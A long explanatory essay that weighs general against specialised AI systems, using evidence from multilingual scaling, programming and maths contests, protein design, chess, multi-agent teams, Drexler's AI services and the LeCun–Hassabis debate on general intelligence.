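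They also fitted a formula for a model's loss in each language, which measures how badly it predicts text:

$$L = L_\infty + A\,\frac{K^{\phi}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{\psi}}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens in each language. *L*<sub>∞</sub> is the loss that would remain with unlimited size and text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *φ* is 0.11, so the loss from limited size grows slowly with the number of languages. The exponent *ψ* is −0.04, so each language needs slightly less text of its own when the model also learns others.

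To cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model has to be 1.4 times as large and trained on 2.74 times as much text, or 32 per cent less text per language. Training computation is proportional to size multiplied by text, so it rises by a factor of about 3.84. Training four separate models of the original size would take 4 times as much computation as training one, so the single larger model saves about 4 per cent. However, it uses about 1.4 times as much computation as a smaller model for every word it processes or generates.

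A specialised model is still better when only one language is needed. Models of the same size, trained on the same total amount of text, did worse in each language as they learned more languages. Performance fell most in English, because training on other languages improves English less than training on English improves them.

In theory, breadth could require even less capacity. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of embedding spaces, in which a model represents pieces of text as points, has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages. It also finds that the curse still occurs in practice and depends on data, computation and how researchers test for it. Some of the interference in present models may therefore be a failure of training rather than an unavoidable result of breadth.

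A general model can also be the starting point for a specialised one. Longpre and colleagues compared training 2-billion-parameter models on one language from scratch with further training a multilingual model of the same size. The multilingual start was better at first, but training from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. 144 billion tokens is roughly the text of a million books. The crossover points would change if the multilingual model had received more or different training. Still, they fit the calculation about pooling, in which other tasks help when examples are scarce but reduce performance when there are plenty.

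### When a generalist matches every specialist

Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, proves that under one condition a generalist gives up nothing. The proof concerns the distinctions that a model makes. A model that cannot tell Spanish from Portuguese, for example, will predict a blend of the two and do worse at both. Its excess loss is:

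$$\Delta_D(\theta) = L_D^*(\theta) - H(Y \mid C, W)$$

Here *θ* is the model and *D* is the mixture of tasks. The first term on the right is the lowest loss possible with the distinctions the model makes. The second is the uncertainty about the next word *Y* that would remain even given the preceding text *C* and the true state of the world *W*.

If a generalist has zero excess loss on an even mixture of tasks, it also has zero excess loss on each task, because excess loss is never negative and an average of non-negative numbers is zero only if they are all zero. No specialist can therefore beat it at any of the tasks. A specialist that ignores a distinction needed for some other task has positive excess loss on that task, so the generalist beats it on any mix of work in which that distinction matters.

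The condition is hard to meet, because a network too small to keep all the necessary distinctions must have positive excess loss. A small average excess loss is not enough, because an average of 0.01 over 100 tasks could come from an excess loss of 1 on a single task, and a specialist might perform better on that task. The theorem also assumes that the model uses the distinctions it has as well as possible, and it ignores how much computation that takes.

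In Levins's terms, a network with enough capacity need not face a trade-off between tasks, but limited capacity can create one. Nobody can check whether a large commercial model meets the condition, since that would require testing it on almost every context. Dalla Riva tested the theory on tiny models instead. Even a generalist has only the distinctions its training required, so models trained on English, French and German predicted Italian and Finnish less well, and did worse still on the Voynich manuscript, an undeciphered medieval text.

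### Experts inside one network

A mixture of experts lets engineers add capacity to a model without making it much slower. Some parts of the network exist in many versions, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, has 128 experts in each layer and uses four at a time, so it uses only about 5 billion of its roughly 117 billion parameters for any one token.

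A mixture-of-experts model can run only the experts its router selects, while the generalist that averages 1,024 experts has to run them all. But the mixture-of-experts model lacks the generalist's limit on regret, and if the router selects badly, the problem may never reach the right expert.

Engineers don't usually assign the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, despite the name. They train the router and the experts together on the same examples, and the resulting division of work need not match any human profession. The router also gets no label identifying the task. As Dalla Riva points out, the whole network is therefore still one fixed function, so his theorem applies to it, though it would not apply to a model whose parameters engineers change for each task.

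Szabo argued that software for choosing algorithms would itself come in many narrow kinds. A router is a partial counterexample. It is a single learned system that chooses experts for every subject, though only from those it was trained with. Designers can divide the work further by combining separate models or agents.

### Programming contests

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two of the company's systems on programming contests, one specialised and one general. Both descend from o1, a general model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before replying, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers.

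OpenAI made the specialist, o1-ioi, by giving o1 extra training on hard programming problems and designing a strategy for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. The system split each problem into its scored parts and wrote 10,000 programs for each part. It ran them on test inputs it had generated and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the limit for human contestants. OpenAI tuned the ranking on problems from earlier years.

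The general model, o3, had more reinforcement learning than o1 but no strategy designed for contests. The table gives ratings on Codeforces, a site that runs programming contests.

| System | Rating | Share of competitors it outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89% |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93% |
| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi, full strategy | 2214 | 98% |
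| o3 | 2724 | 99.8% |

o3's rating is 510 points higher than that of o1-ioi, the specialised system, so o3 should finish above it in about 95 per cent of contests. On the 2024 Olympiad problems, where a gold medal needed about 360 points out of 600, o1-ioi scored 213 and o3 scored about 396. o1-ioi reached 362 only when OpenAI let it submit 10,000 programs per problem.

For each Olympiad problem, o3 wrote about 1,000 programs, far fewer than o1-ioi, and submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often used a checking method it had learned on its own. It wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the two programs' outputs on small cases.

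This is good evidence that a model can learn strategies that replace hand-designed ones, but much weaker evidence that a generalist beats a specialist given the same resources, because o3 had significantly more training computation than o1. Comparing o1 with o1-ioi is closer to a fair test of specialisation, since both started from the same model. Specialisation added 541 points, though part of that gain came from extra training and from writing thousands of programs. OpenAI did not report how o3 would have done with the same specialised treatment.

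Hand-designed strategies still help people who have only a weaker model. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used a similar method of grouping and ranking programs in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*. With it, gpt-oss-120b became the first model with freely available parameters to reach gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad.

### Mathematics

Specialised AI systems were the first to come close to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which school students solve six problems for up to 42 points. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 points, one short of gold. AlphaProof searched for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 handled geometry. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants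 have nine hours for all six problems.

A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points with language models, as Chen (2026) notes in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. These models read the problems in English and finished within the contestants' time limit. They were much more general than AlphaProof, though Google had given its model worked solutions and advice on Olympiad problems.

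Two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), got perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026, according to an AFP story in ABC Color, *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. Huawei entered a specialised system, which 钟 (2026), in *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*, describes as an agent designed for competitions rather than a general model, with tools for algebra and for drawing geometric figures. Xiaohongshu entered a large language model, dots-note-3.0, which is closer to a generalist, although a company can tune a language model heavily for mathematics.

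The investor Deedy Das gave the same problems to four other models, and all of them scored the maximum of 42, as reported in InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. ШІ вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Three came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, which make general models, and one came from Axiom Math, which specialises in mathematics. Both kinds of system now reach the maximum, so the Olympiad no longer shows which is better.

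GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It also solved the last problem in that tier that no AI had solved, as henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*. The same model operates computers, browses the web and writes software. Szabo's view of general intelligence gave little reason to expect that a system this broad could reach the top of a demanding mathematical test.

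General models still have different strengths. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares them on indices compiled by the research group Epoch AI. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Overall, Astra led by 166 to 164.

In results since 2024, general models overtook an earlier generation of specialised systems and then matched new ones at the top of the scale. The companies have published too little for anyone to work out how much computation each system needed.

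### Proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind system, predicts this shape from the sequence of amino acids. In 2020 it reached an accuracy that biologists had sought for decades. It is a specialised system trained on known protein structures, and its designers built in some knowledge of geometry and evolution.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. AlphaFold does a different task, predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence. The GPT-6 models are weak at this, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

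In the main laboratory test, GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to one of five targets. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to make. Of the 322 proteins tested, 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their target. Results varied by target, with 18 successes for one and only one for another.

The table compares OpenAI's general models with specialised ones. Its sources are oaoage and 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), which also gives the success rate from the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model.

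| Task | OpenAI's general models | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|
| Designing small proteins that bind a target (laboratory) | 10.9%, with help from specialised models | 19% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein around a fixed fragment (computer test) | 43.7% | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold (computer test) | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule attaches to a protein (computer test) | 93% | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

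The laboratory figures come from separate experiments, so the gap between 10.9 and 19 per cent may partly reflect harder targets or different methods. An unreleased OpenAI model achieved the 43.7 per cent, while GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that test. RFdiffusion dates from 2023 and DiffDock-L from 2024, so the general models had the advantage of being two or three years newer.

The score for attaching small molecules is the most impressive, but OpenAI acknowledges that memorisation may have affected some of the benchmark scores. A model that has read much of the scientific literature may have seen the answers. Memorisation is less likely to have affected the laboratory results, because the proteins were new.

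GPT-6.2 can also write sequences itself. In a second experiment, it redesigned the parts of six antibody fragments that attach to their target, and 128 of the 182 new versions bound. This is easier than creating a binder from scratch, because the rest of each fragment already had the right shape.

GPT-6 Astra was trained with far more computing resources than AlphaFold. DeepMind described AlphaFold's training in 2020 as roughly equivalent to running 100 to 200 graphics processors (GPUs) for a few weeks. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs for Astra, according to 快科技's *OpenAI史上最强！GPT-6一天攻破5道至今未解数学难题* (2026). OpenAI trained Astra for far more than biology, so the whole amount can't be attributed to proteins. But nobody has trained a specialised protein model on that scale, and such a model might outperform both AlphaFold and Astra.

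OpenAI had earlier tried a compromise between the two approaches. In 2025 it took a small version of its general model GPT-4o and trained it further, mostly on protein sequences, to make a specialist called GPT-4b micro. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* reports that specialised models of this kind improved predictably on protein tests as model size and training data increased, much as general models do on ordinary language.

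### Chess

The advantage of specialised systems over general ones is clearest in chess. Stockfish, a free chess program, examines millions of positions a second on an ordinary computer and plays far better than any human. In August 2025, eight general language models played a knockout tournament on Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data-science contests, without help from a chess program. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0, but the games included blunders that a decent club player would avoid. Newer models probably play better, but they would need to improve enormously to compete with Stockfish.

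Stockfish wins because fast, exact search works well in chess, and a language model that produces its moves as text searches very slowly. Its advantage does not come from a larger training budget, since o3 almost certainly used more computation in training. The result is strong evidence for Szabo's premise that a specialist outperforms a generalist in its own niche, at least for a task with fixed rules and a good specialised method that is already known.

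However, a general model that can run software does not have to play chess unaided. It can download Stockfish, a specialised chess engine, and play the moves Stockfish chooses, as a human could. The general model then plays no worse than anyone else with a copy.

### The bitter lesson

Chess is also one of the main examples in Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own knowledge of a subject into their programs. This helps at first, but progress then slows, and methods that rely on search and learning overtake these programs as computers get cheaper. The lesson is bitter for the researchers because their knowledge turns out to matter so little.

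Sutton's essay is about where a system's knowledge comes from. A narrow system can learn its knowledge just as a broad one can, so the essay does not show that general AI will beat specialised AI, though people often cite it as evidence for that.

| Source of knowledge | One narrow field | Many fields |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly written in by people | MYCIN, a 1970s program that diagnosed infections using rules from doctors | Cyc, a collection of common-sense facts that people began writing in the 1980s |
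| Mostly learned | AlphaZero's chess network | GPT-6 Astra |

Google DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of chess and let it learn by playing against itself. In a 1,000-game match against the Stockfish of the time, a chess program that judged positions by rules programmers had written, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. DeepMind used the same fairly general learning method for Go and the Japanese game shogi, but it trained a separate network for each game, and each network could play only one.

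In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and they later removed all the hand-written evaluation rules. Relying less on human knowledge of chess made Stockfish stronger, but it remained just as specialised.

OpenAI's programming results fit Sutton's argument well, since o3 learned better strategies than the ones people had designed for o1-ioi. The results and the argument both count against specialised systems that engineers build by hand, the kind Szabo mostly had in mind in 2012, but they don't show whether a system that learns one task will lose to a system that learns a thousand.

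Sutton's argument is about which assumptions remain useful as computation grows. It can't mean that a learner should start with no assumptions, because the No Free Lunch theorem rules that out. The geometric assumptions built into AlphaFold, for example, were still useful in 2020, when protein structures were scarce and expensive to measure.

### Larger budgets or greater breadth

Testing whether breadth itself helps would require training two systems with the same size, computation and tools, one on a single task and one on many, and comparing them on the single task. Most head-to-head comparisons change several of these factors at once. The multilingual experiments come closest to a fair test, and their results depend on what counts as equal resources. A generalist with the resources of one specialist does worse in each language, but it can match all the specialists with slightly less than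 their combined resources.

Tools can matter as much as training. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzles that test whether an AI can work out new rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7 per cent, at a cost of $26,000, with the standard software that connects a model to the puzzles. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) reports a score of 99.9 per cent with a set-up adapted to the provider. This 37-point gap between two set-ups of the same model is larger than many gaps between general and specialised systems.

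Some newer tests partly control for spending. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes 68 open mathematical problems, each stated in Lean, that AI systems must settle within a fixed budget. The budget makes it harder to win just by spending more on each attempt, but it doesn't include what a company spent on training.

Breadth also partly explains the difference in budgets. Suppose a company spends $1 billion to train a general model and sells it to 1,000 trades, each of which brings in $2 million. A firm that serves only one of those trades, and earns the same amount from it, would lose money if it spent more than $2 million on training. The general model then has 500 times the training budget, even if learning the other 999 trades adds nothing to its skill at that one.

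The confound matters a great deal to a scientist who wants to know whether learning many tasks makes a system better at each, but much less to Szabo's claim about the marketplace. Customers don't care whether a product is better because it is broad or because its maker could afford to train it for longer. Selling one product to many trades helps pay for that longer training, an advantage that Szabo's argument from the division of labour leaves out.

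Specialised systems keep an advantage in running costs. Astra cost $50 per million tokens of output at its release, according to 李 (2026), in *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*. At that price, an answer that takes 20,000 tokens of reasoning costs $1, and a firm that needs a million such answers a year would pay $1 million. If a specialised program did the job equally well, with development costs of $500,000 and almost no running costs, it would pay for itself in six months at that firm, but would take 500 years at a firm that needs only 1,000 answers a year.

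## Building generality out of specialists

A company might connect many specialised programs into one system, hoping to get the breadth of a general model while keeping running costs low. In *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, Armstrong said this was his usual picture of how AI could become dangerous. But he doubted that very different intelligences would be easy to connect, and he added a small numerical model to explore what would happen if they weren't.

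### Armstrong's model

The model scores a mind from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific ability, and multiplies the three scores to get the mind's power. Armstrong chose multiplication because he took Dai's question about evolution to imply that a more general rival would overpower any mind that is very weak in one ability. He then assumed that the first three minds in the table take equal effort to build.

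| Mind | Social, spatial, scientific | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Generalist | 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| Partial specialist | 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| Social specialist | 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |
| Social and spatial specialists joined | 21, 21, 5 | 2,205 |

If the two specialists in the last row kept their full strengths, they would score 100, 100 and 5, for a power of 50,000. Armstrong supposed instead that they connect so badly that each strength falls to 21. The builder then spends twice the effort and gets a weaker mind than the social specialist alone.

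Both results depend on the numbers he chose. When abilities are multiplied, a balanced mind has the most power for any fixed total of points. The social specialist wins only because the same effort gives it 110 points and the generalist 30. If that effort gave a generalist 14 points in each ability, its power would be 2,744 and it would win. If the joined mind scored 23 instead of 21 on each of its two strengths, its power would be 2,645, more than either specialist's.

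Armstrong gave reasons why lopsided minds might be easy to create. For example, adding spatial ability to a social mind might upset a delicate balance, or a narrow mind might improve itself more easily. He claimed only that this was possible. Dai pointed out that a person and a narrow program already form a lopsided mind together, because the person supplies a minimum of the other abilities.

### Dividing a project between different skills

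One reader replied that computer scientists already know the best way to combine experts, a voting method called the weighted majority algorithm. Like the mixture of 1,024 experts, this method works when several experts answer the same question. Armstrong answered that the hard case is combining experts from different areas, such as a program with social skills and one that predicts the stock market.

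Another reader gave the example of planning an expedition like Columbus's. The planner has to divide time between courting royalty for money, inspecting the ships and testing the crew. The experts on these subjects answer different questions, so they have nothing to vote on.

Suppose the ships have a 50 per cent chance of surviving the voyage, the crew has an 80 per cent chance of staying loyal, and the expedition needs both. Its chance of success is 40 per cent if the two are independent. One more day of work would raise either figure by 10 points. A day on the ships raises the chance of success to 48 per cent, and a day on the crew raises it to 45 per cent. Neither expert can work out where the day is better spent without the other's figure. The problem becomes harder if safer ships need larger crews, because each expert's figures then depend on the other's decisions.

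Turning a question about a whole expedition into predicting a sequence of bits doesn't teach an expert on crews to answer it. This counts against the view of some readers that the difficulty is only practical because every prediction problem can in principle be converted this way. If experts reported more uncertainty on questions outside their own area, the planner could better decide whom to trust, but would still need a way to divide the time.

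### What a handover costs

Companies now build teams of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. These teams allow researchers to measure what is lost when one agent passes work to another. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a theorem of information theory:

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M)$$

Here *Y* is the right answer, *C* is everything the first agent has read, *M* is the message it writes from that material, and *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. The message can't reveal more about the answer than the material did. Tran and Kiela compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several facts, giving each the same reasoning budget. At every budget except the smallest, the single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best.

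The theorem favours a single agent only if it makes full use of what it has read, but language models become less reliable as the text in front of them grows. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh this against the losses from handovers. In their example, an agent checks a ledger one transaction at a time. A fresh agent fails on about 1 per cent of transactions, but if one agent keeps everything in view, its failure rate rises to 5 per cent by the 22nd transaction and 19 per cent by the 100th. Each handover adds a loss of about 2 per cent. With these figures, a team that changes agents after every transaction is more likely than a single agent to get the whole ledger right once the ledger has 22 transactions.

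They then used measurements of one model to predict that a team of agents handling five steps each would start to win at about 10 steps. When tested, the team did win at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they didn't test anything shorter than 20.

Armstrong had asked how anyone would automate building interfaces between different programs. Anchan and Sen describe a comparison by Jwalapuram and colleagues that suggests this is still difficult. Six systems that organise teams automatically nearly always lost to taking several answers from one model and picking the most common. But when an expert designed the division of work for a text-heavy task, GPT-5's score rose from 57.0 to 96.5. A good interface can evidently be very valuable, even between copies of the same model, but the automated systems were poor at finding one.

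### Making specialists when they are needed

Kaj Sotala suggested that the closest thing to a module for general intelligence might be a "skill acquisition module", which would not be generally intelligent itself but would produce specialised modules for particular subjects. People can acquire very different skills, but perhaps only in subjects that they can translate into ways of thinking they were born with. Someone born with a few more of these ways of thinking might therefore seem superintelligent.

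On this view, one learner produces all the specialists, so nobody has to join ones that different builders made separately, and the learner may be able to make them fit together.

The essay *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?* contrasts two accounts of how a general mind could work. In the compact account, one method that isn't built from narrower ones works well across real-world problems. In the ensemble account, a general mind selects, creates and combines many narrow methods.

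The essay argues that the human brain is an ensemble. Some people cannot recognise faces but can still recognise objects, and a few have the opposite problem. Experience also narrows the ability to recognise faces. Six-month-old babies tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. This is good evidence that learning produces specialised skills, but weaker evidence that no compact method exists, because, as the essay acknowledges, evolution may have just kept extending an existing ensemble.

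A commenter objected that the two accounts leave out the most important distinction, which is between an ensemble that can create new specialists as it needs them and one that is limited to those it already has. The essay's author replied that the ensemble account was mostly about the first kind. The machinery that creates the specialists could be compact, so Sotala's suggestion fits parts of both accounts.

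The accounts still differ on what an improvement would achieve. Suppose someone takes 1,000 hours to learn a trade, and a better ability to acquire skills would halve this. The improvement would save 500 hours on the next trade but would not make the person better at trades they had already learned. A better compact method would improve their performance in all of those trades at once.

### Drexler's AI services

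In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler proposed a much larger ensemble, which he called comprehensive AI services. He expected largely separate systems to translate languages, prove theorems and design aircraft, each using narrower services for parts of its work. Some services would develop new ones. Drexler argued that a collection able to develop any service on demand would amount to general intelligence, even with no general agent in it.

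Scott Alexander compares the idea to physical machines in *Book Review* (2019). A human body can run, lift and fight, but engineers built the car, the crane and the gun separately, and each does its job better than a body can.

The collection needs a way to find the right service for each task. Drexler suggested representing tasks and services as points in a space with many dimensions, where suitable services lie close to the task. Online shops already recommend products this way, and one algorithm can find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million points in milliseconds. If no service is close enough, the task goes to a slower service that trains a new one. Only the first customer with that kind of task has to wait for the training.

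This finds a service for a task, but somebody must first divide the project into tasks. Drexler left that to higher-level services and argued that most work already divides naturally. A chemical company would gain little by merging its daily work in organic chemistry, finance and customer relations, and its managers need to know only a small part of what each department knows. This argument is persuasive for work that people have already organised into departments, but less so for a new kind of project, where nobody yet knows which parts will affect one another.

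Alexander objected that many tasks need general intelligence. Planning a defence against nuclear attack, for example, has few precedents to learn from and requires common sense drawn from many subjects. Drexler accepted that some services would need broad knowledge and reasoning, but denied that they had to be agents with goals of their own. This answer preserves his argument about agents, but it means the collection would not consist only of specialists.

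Drexler's idea of separate services has held up better than his forecast that separate systems would provide them. A single language model can now fill many specialised roles, such as translating, writing software and proving theorems.

### A market of agents

Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, built a team of this kind and used a market instead of a manager to coordinate it. Each agent has an instruction about when to step in, another about what to do, a fixed bid and some money. Work on a task proceeds as follows:

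1. Every agent checks whether the current state of the work fits its instruction for stepping in.
2. Among the agents that qualify, the one with the highest bid acts.
3. That agent pays its bid to the agent that acted before it, or to the system if it is the first.
4. The last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task.

Suppose a planner bids 2, a solver bids 5 and a writer bids 8, and a correct answer earns 10. The planner pays 2 and receives 5, the solver pays 5 and receives 8, and the writer pays 8 and receives 10, so all three make a profit. If the answer is wrong, the writer loses 8. A writer that keeps losing will go bankrupt, and then nobody pays the solver for its work. Early agents therefore earn money over time only if their work helps later agents succeed, although nobody grades the early work directly.

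Agents also pay rent from time to time, and the system removes any that run out of money. It replaces them with altered copies of rich agents or corrected versions of bankrupt ones. Each new agent bids slightly more than its competitors, which guarantees it at least one trial.

Qi and colleagues tested the market on competition mathematics, financial research, scientific research, designing computations for an AI chip, and the cost of moving data between cloud computing centres. They restricted most agents to one role, one tool or short answers, but a "complete agent" could attempt a whole task alone. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the tasks.

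| Task | Market, mean | Market, best run | Complete agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 43.9 | 57.0 | 51.9 |
| Financial research | 52.5 | 65.0 | 45.0 |
| Scientific research | 8.5 | 20.0 | 1.8 (mean), 5.0 (best) |

In mathematics, Qi and colleagues emphasise the rise from 15.9 per cent before training to 57.0 per cent, but the second figure is from the best run. The market greatly improved a set of restricted agents, but on average it scored eight points below a complete, unrestricted agent based on the same model. In financial research the market was ahead on average, but by only one and a half questions out of 20.

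On the chip task, where lower scores are better, the market averaged 39.3, the complete agent 43.1, and DOSA, a specialised method that uses no language model, 80.2. Most of the improvement over DOSA therefore came from using a general language model, and the market lowered the complete agent's score by about another 9 per cent. The market's best attempt at the cloud task reduced the cost to 657, compared with 930 for a single coding agent that repeatedly revised its program.

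The auctions may also matter less than the turnover of agents. In financial research, removing the auctions lowered the mean score from 52.5 to 48.0, a difference of about one question. The score fell to 33.5 when the system stopped copying successful agents, and to 26.0 when it stopped replacing failed agents with corrected versions.

### The generalist that did not take over

Szabo predicted that specialists would beat a general intelligence in the marketplace, and Qi and colleagues ran a small test that seems to support him. Each agent in the financial task normally had one of four tools. The researchers added an agent with all four, which multiplied briefly after about 11 tasks and then fell back to a single copy. By late in training, the agents that searched company filings and those that searched the web each numbered roughly five to eight.

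The agents' instructions may explain why. The filing specialist's instructions became more exact about choosing the right company, document and financial year, while the generalist's filled up with broad advice, such as to check sources against each other and keep definitions consistent.

However, every agent in the market used the same general language model with fixed parameters. The agents differed in their instructions, tools and bids, so the test compared narrow and broad roles for the same general model. The result fits Adam Smith's division of labour, but it doesn't show a specialised system beating a general one. Sharing a model also removed most of Armstrong's interface problem, because all the agents could read and write the same language.

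A job title alone probably wouldn't have helped. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, did no better with a professional role than with no role. Specialisation helped only when it gave the model a procedure to follow.

The market also sometimes favoured broader agents. One early success in scientific research took ten steps and involved five roles, including an agent that repeatedly checked the work. The agent that did the calculations later acquired instructions to do many of these checks itself. A subsequent task took only three steps, although 14 agents were available. The same instructions had developed mainly on physics and chemistry problems, but they also helped with biology. One later task still took ten steps and involved all five roles, so the market hadn't replaced its specialists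 with one generalist.

### How much specialists need to understand each other

In *Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks*, Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2026) studied teams of standard search algorithms rather than language models. Each team had to choose values for 32 variables. They ran about 1.7 million trials, covering four team sizes, 18 patterns of connection, 30 mathematical tasks and four limits on how far an agent could search at each step.

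In this study, a specialist is an agent that can interpret the actions of only a few colleagues, and a generalist can interpret those of many. All the agents in a team are equally good at searching, so the experiment isolates the effect of mutual understanding and leaves out the main advantage of specialists, which is greater skill at their own work.

That effect depended on the task. Teams with more connections did better when they had to find new solutions, choose between options or coordinate their actions, and the benefit was largest for coordination. When the agents had competing aims, teams did better with mostly specialists and a few generalists to mediate between them. Too much mutual understanding may have led agents with competing aims to settle on a poor compromise too early.

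The limits on searching mattered too. The table shows results for teams of eight, with performance measured from 0 to 1.

| Search range per step | Specialists with no connections | Generalists connected to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| ±10% | 0.956 after 11 steps | 0.896 after 14 steps |
| ±1% | 0.937 after 76 steps | 0.873 after 59 steps |
| ±0.1% | 0.628 after 97 steps | 0.674 after 91 steps |

Each agent in a team of eight controls four variables. If each variable has ten possible values, a specialist that considers only its own four has 10,000 combinations to search, while a generalist that considers all 32 has 10<sup>32</sup>. Specialists therefore search a wide range more thoroughly. But when agents can take only tiny steps, they have little to search, and information about their colleagues helps them choose the right direction. Even then, teams with about half the possible connections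 reached 99.7 per cent of the fully connected teams' performance, though they took longer.

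## What follows for artificial general intelligence

A system built from specialised parts can perform many tasks, but people disagree about whether that makes it generally intelligent, and some doubt that anything is. In December 2025, two of the best-known AI researchers argued about this in public.

### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on the podcast The Information Bottleneck (*EP20*, 2025) that there is no such thing as general intelligence, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. People use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but he thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general. His main example was chess, which people play badly compared with machines because they lack the memory to search through many possible continuations. Robots also still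 can't do what any cat can, although computers mastered calculus decades ago.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. But he said a general system could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are approximately such systems. As for chess, he thought it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all, along with science and the Boeing 747.

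LeCun gave a fuller answer in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a paper he wrote with three colleagues (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They deny that humans have either kind of intelligence. Even if a brain could compute anything with unlimited resources, real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

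Hassabis's appeal to computing theory is weak. Given enough memory, a new laptop can also run any program, and nobody would call it intelligent. A machine that can run a program can't necessarily find it. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, adds that a universal machine usually runs another machine's program much more slowly than the original does. The intelligence might also lie in the program rather than in the machine that runs it.

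A mind can learn only a tiny sliver of all possible rules, but the same is true of every finite machine. Suppose a rule gives a yes or no answer based on 20 facts, each of which is true or false. There are 1,048,576 combinations of facts, so there are 2<sup>1,048,576</sup> possible rules. A learner with a million bits of memory can represent at most 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> of them, which is one in 2<sup>48,576</sup>. A learner with a trillion bits runs into the same limit at 40 facts. But nearly all of these rules are patternless and useless, so failing to learn them is a poor reason to call a mind specialised.

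### Words and facts

Much of this dispute is about vocabulary. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He argues that human intelligence evolved to be useful to one species, and concludes, "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". Hassabis also expects such machines, but he calls them AGI.

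They also agreed, at least in January 2026, that AI still fell short of human intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported from the World Economic Forum in Davos that Hassabis considered the systems of the time "nowhere near" human-level AGI. The models both men were discussing are now almost a year old.

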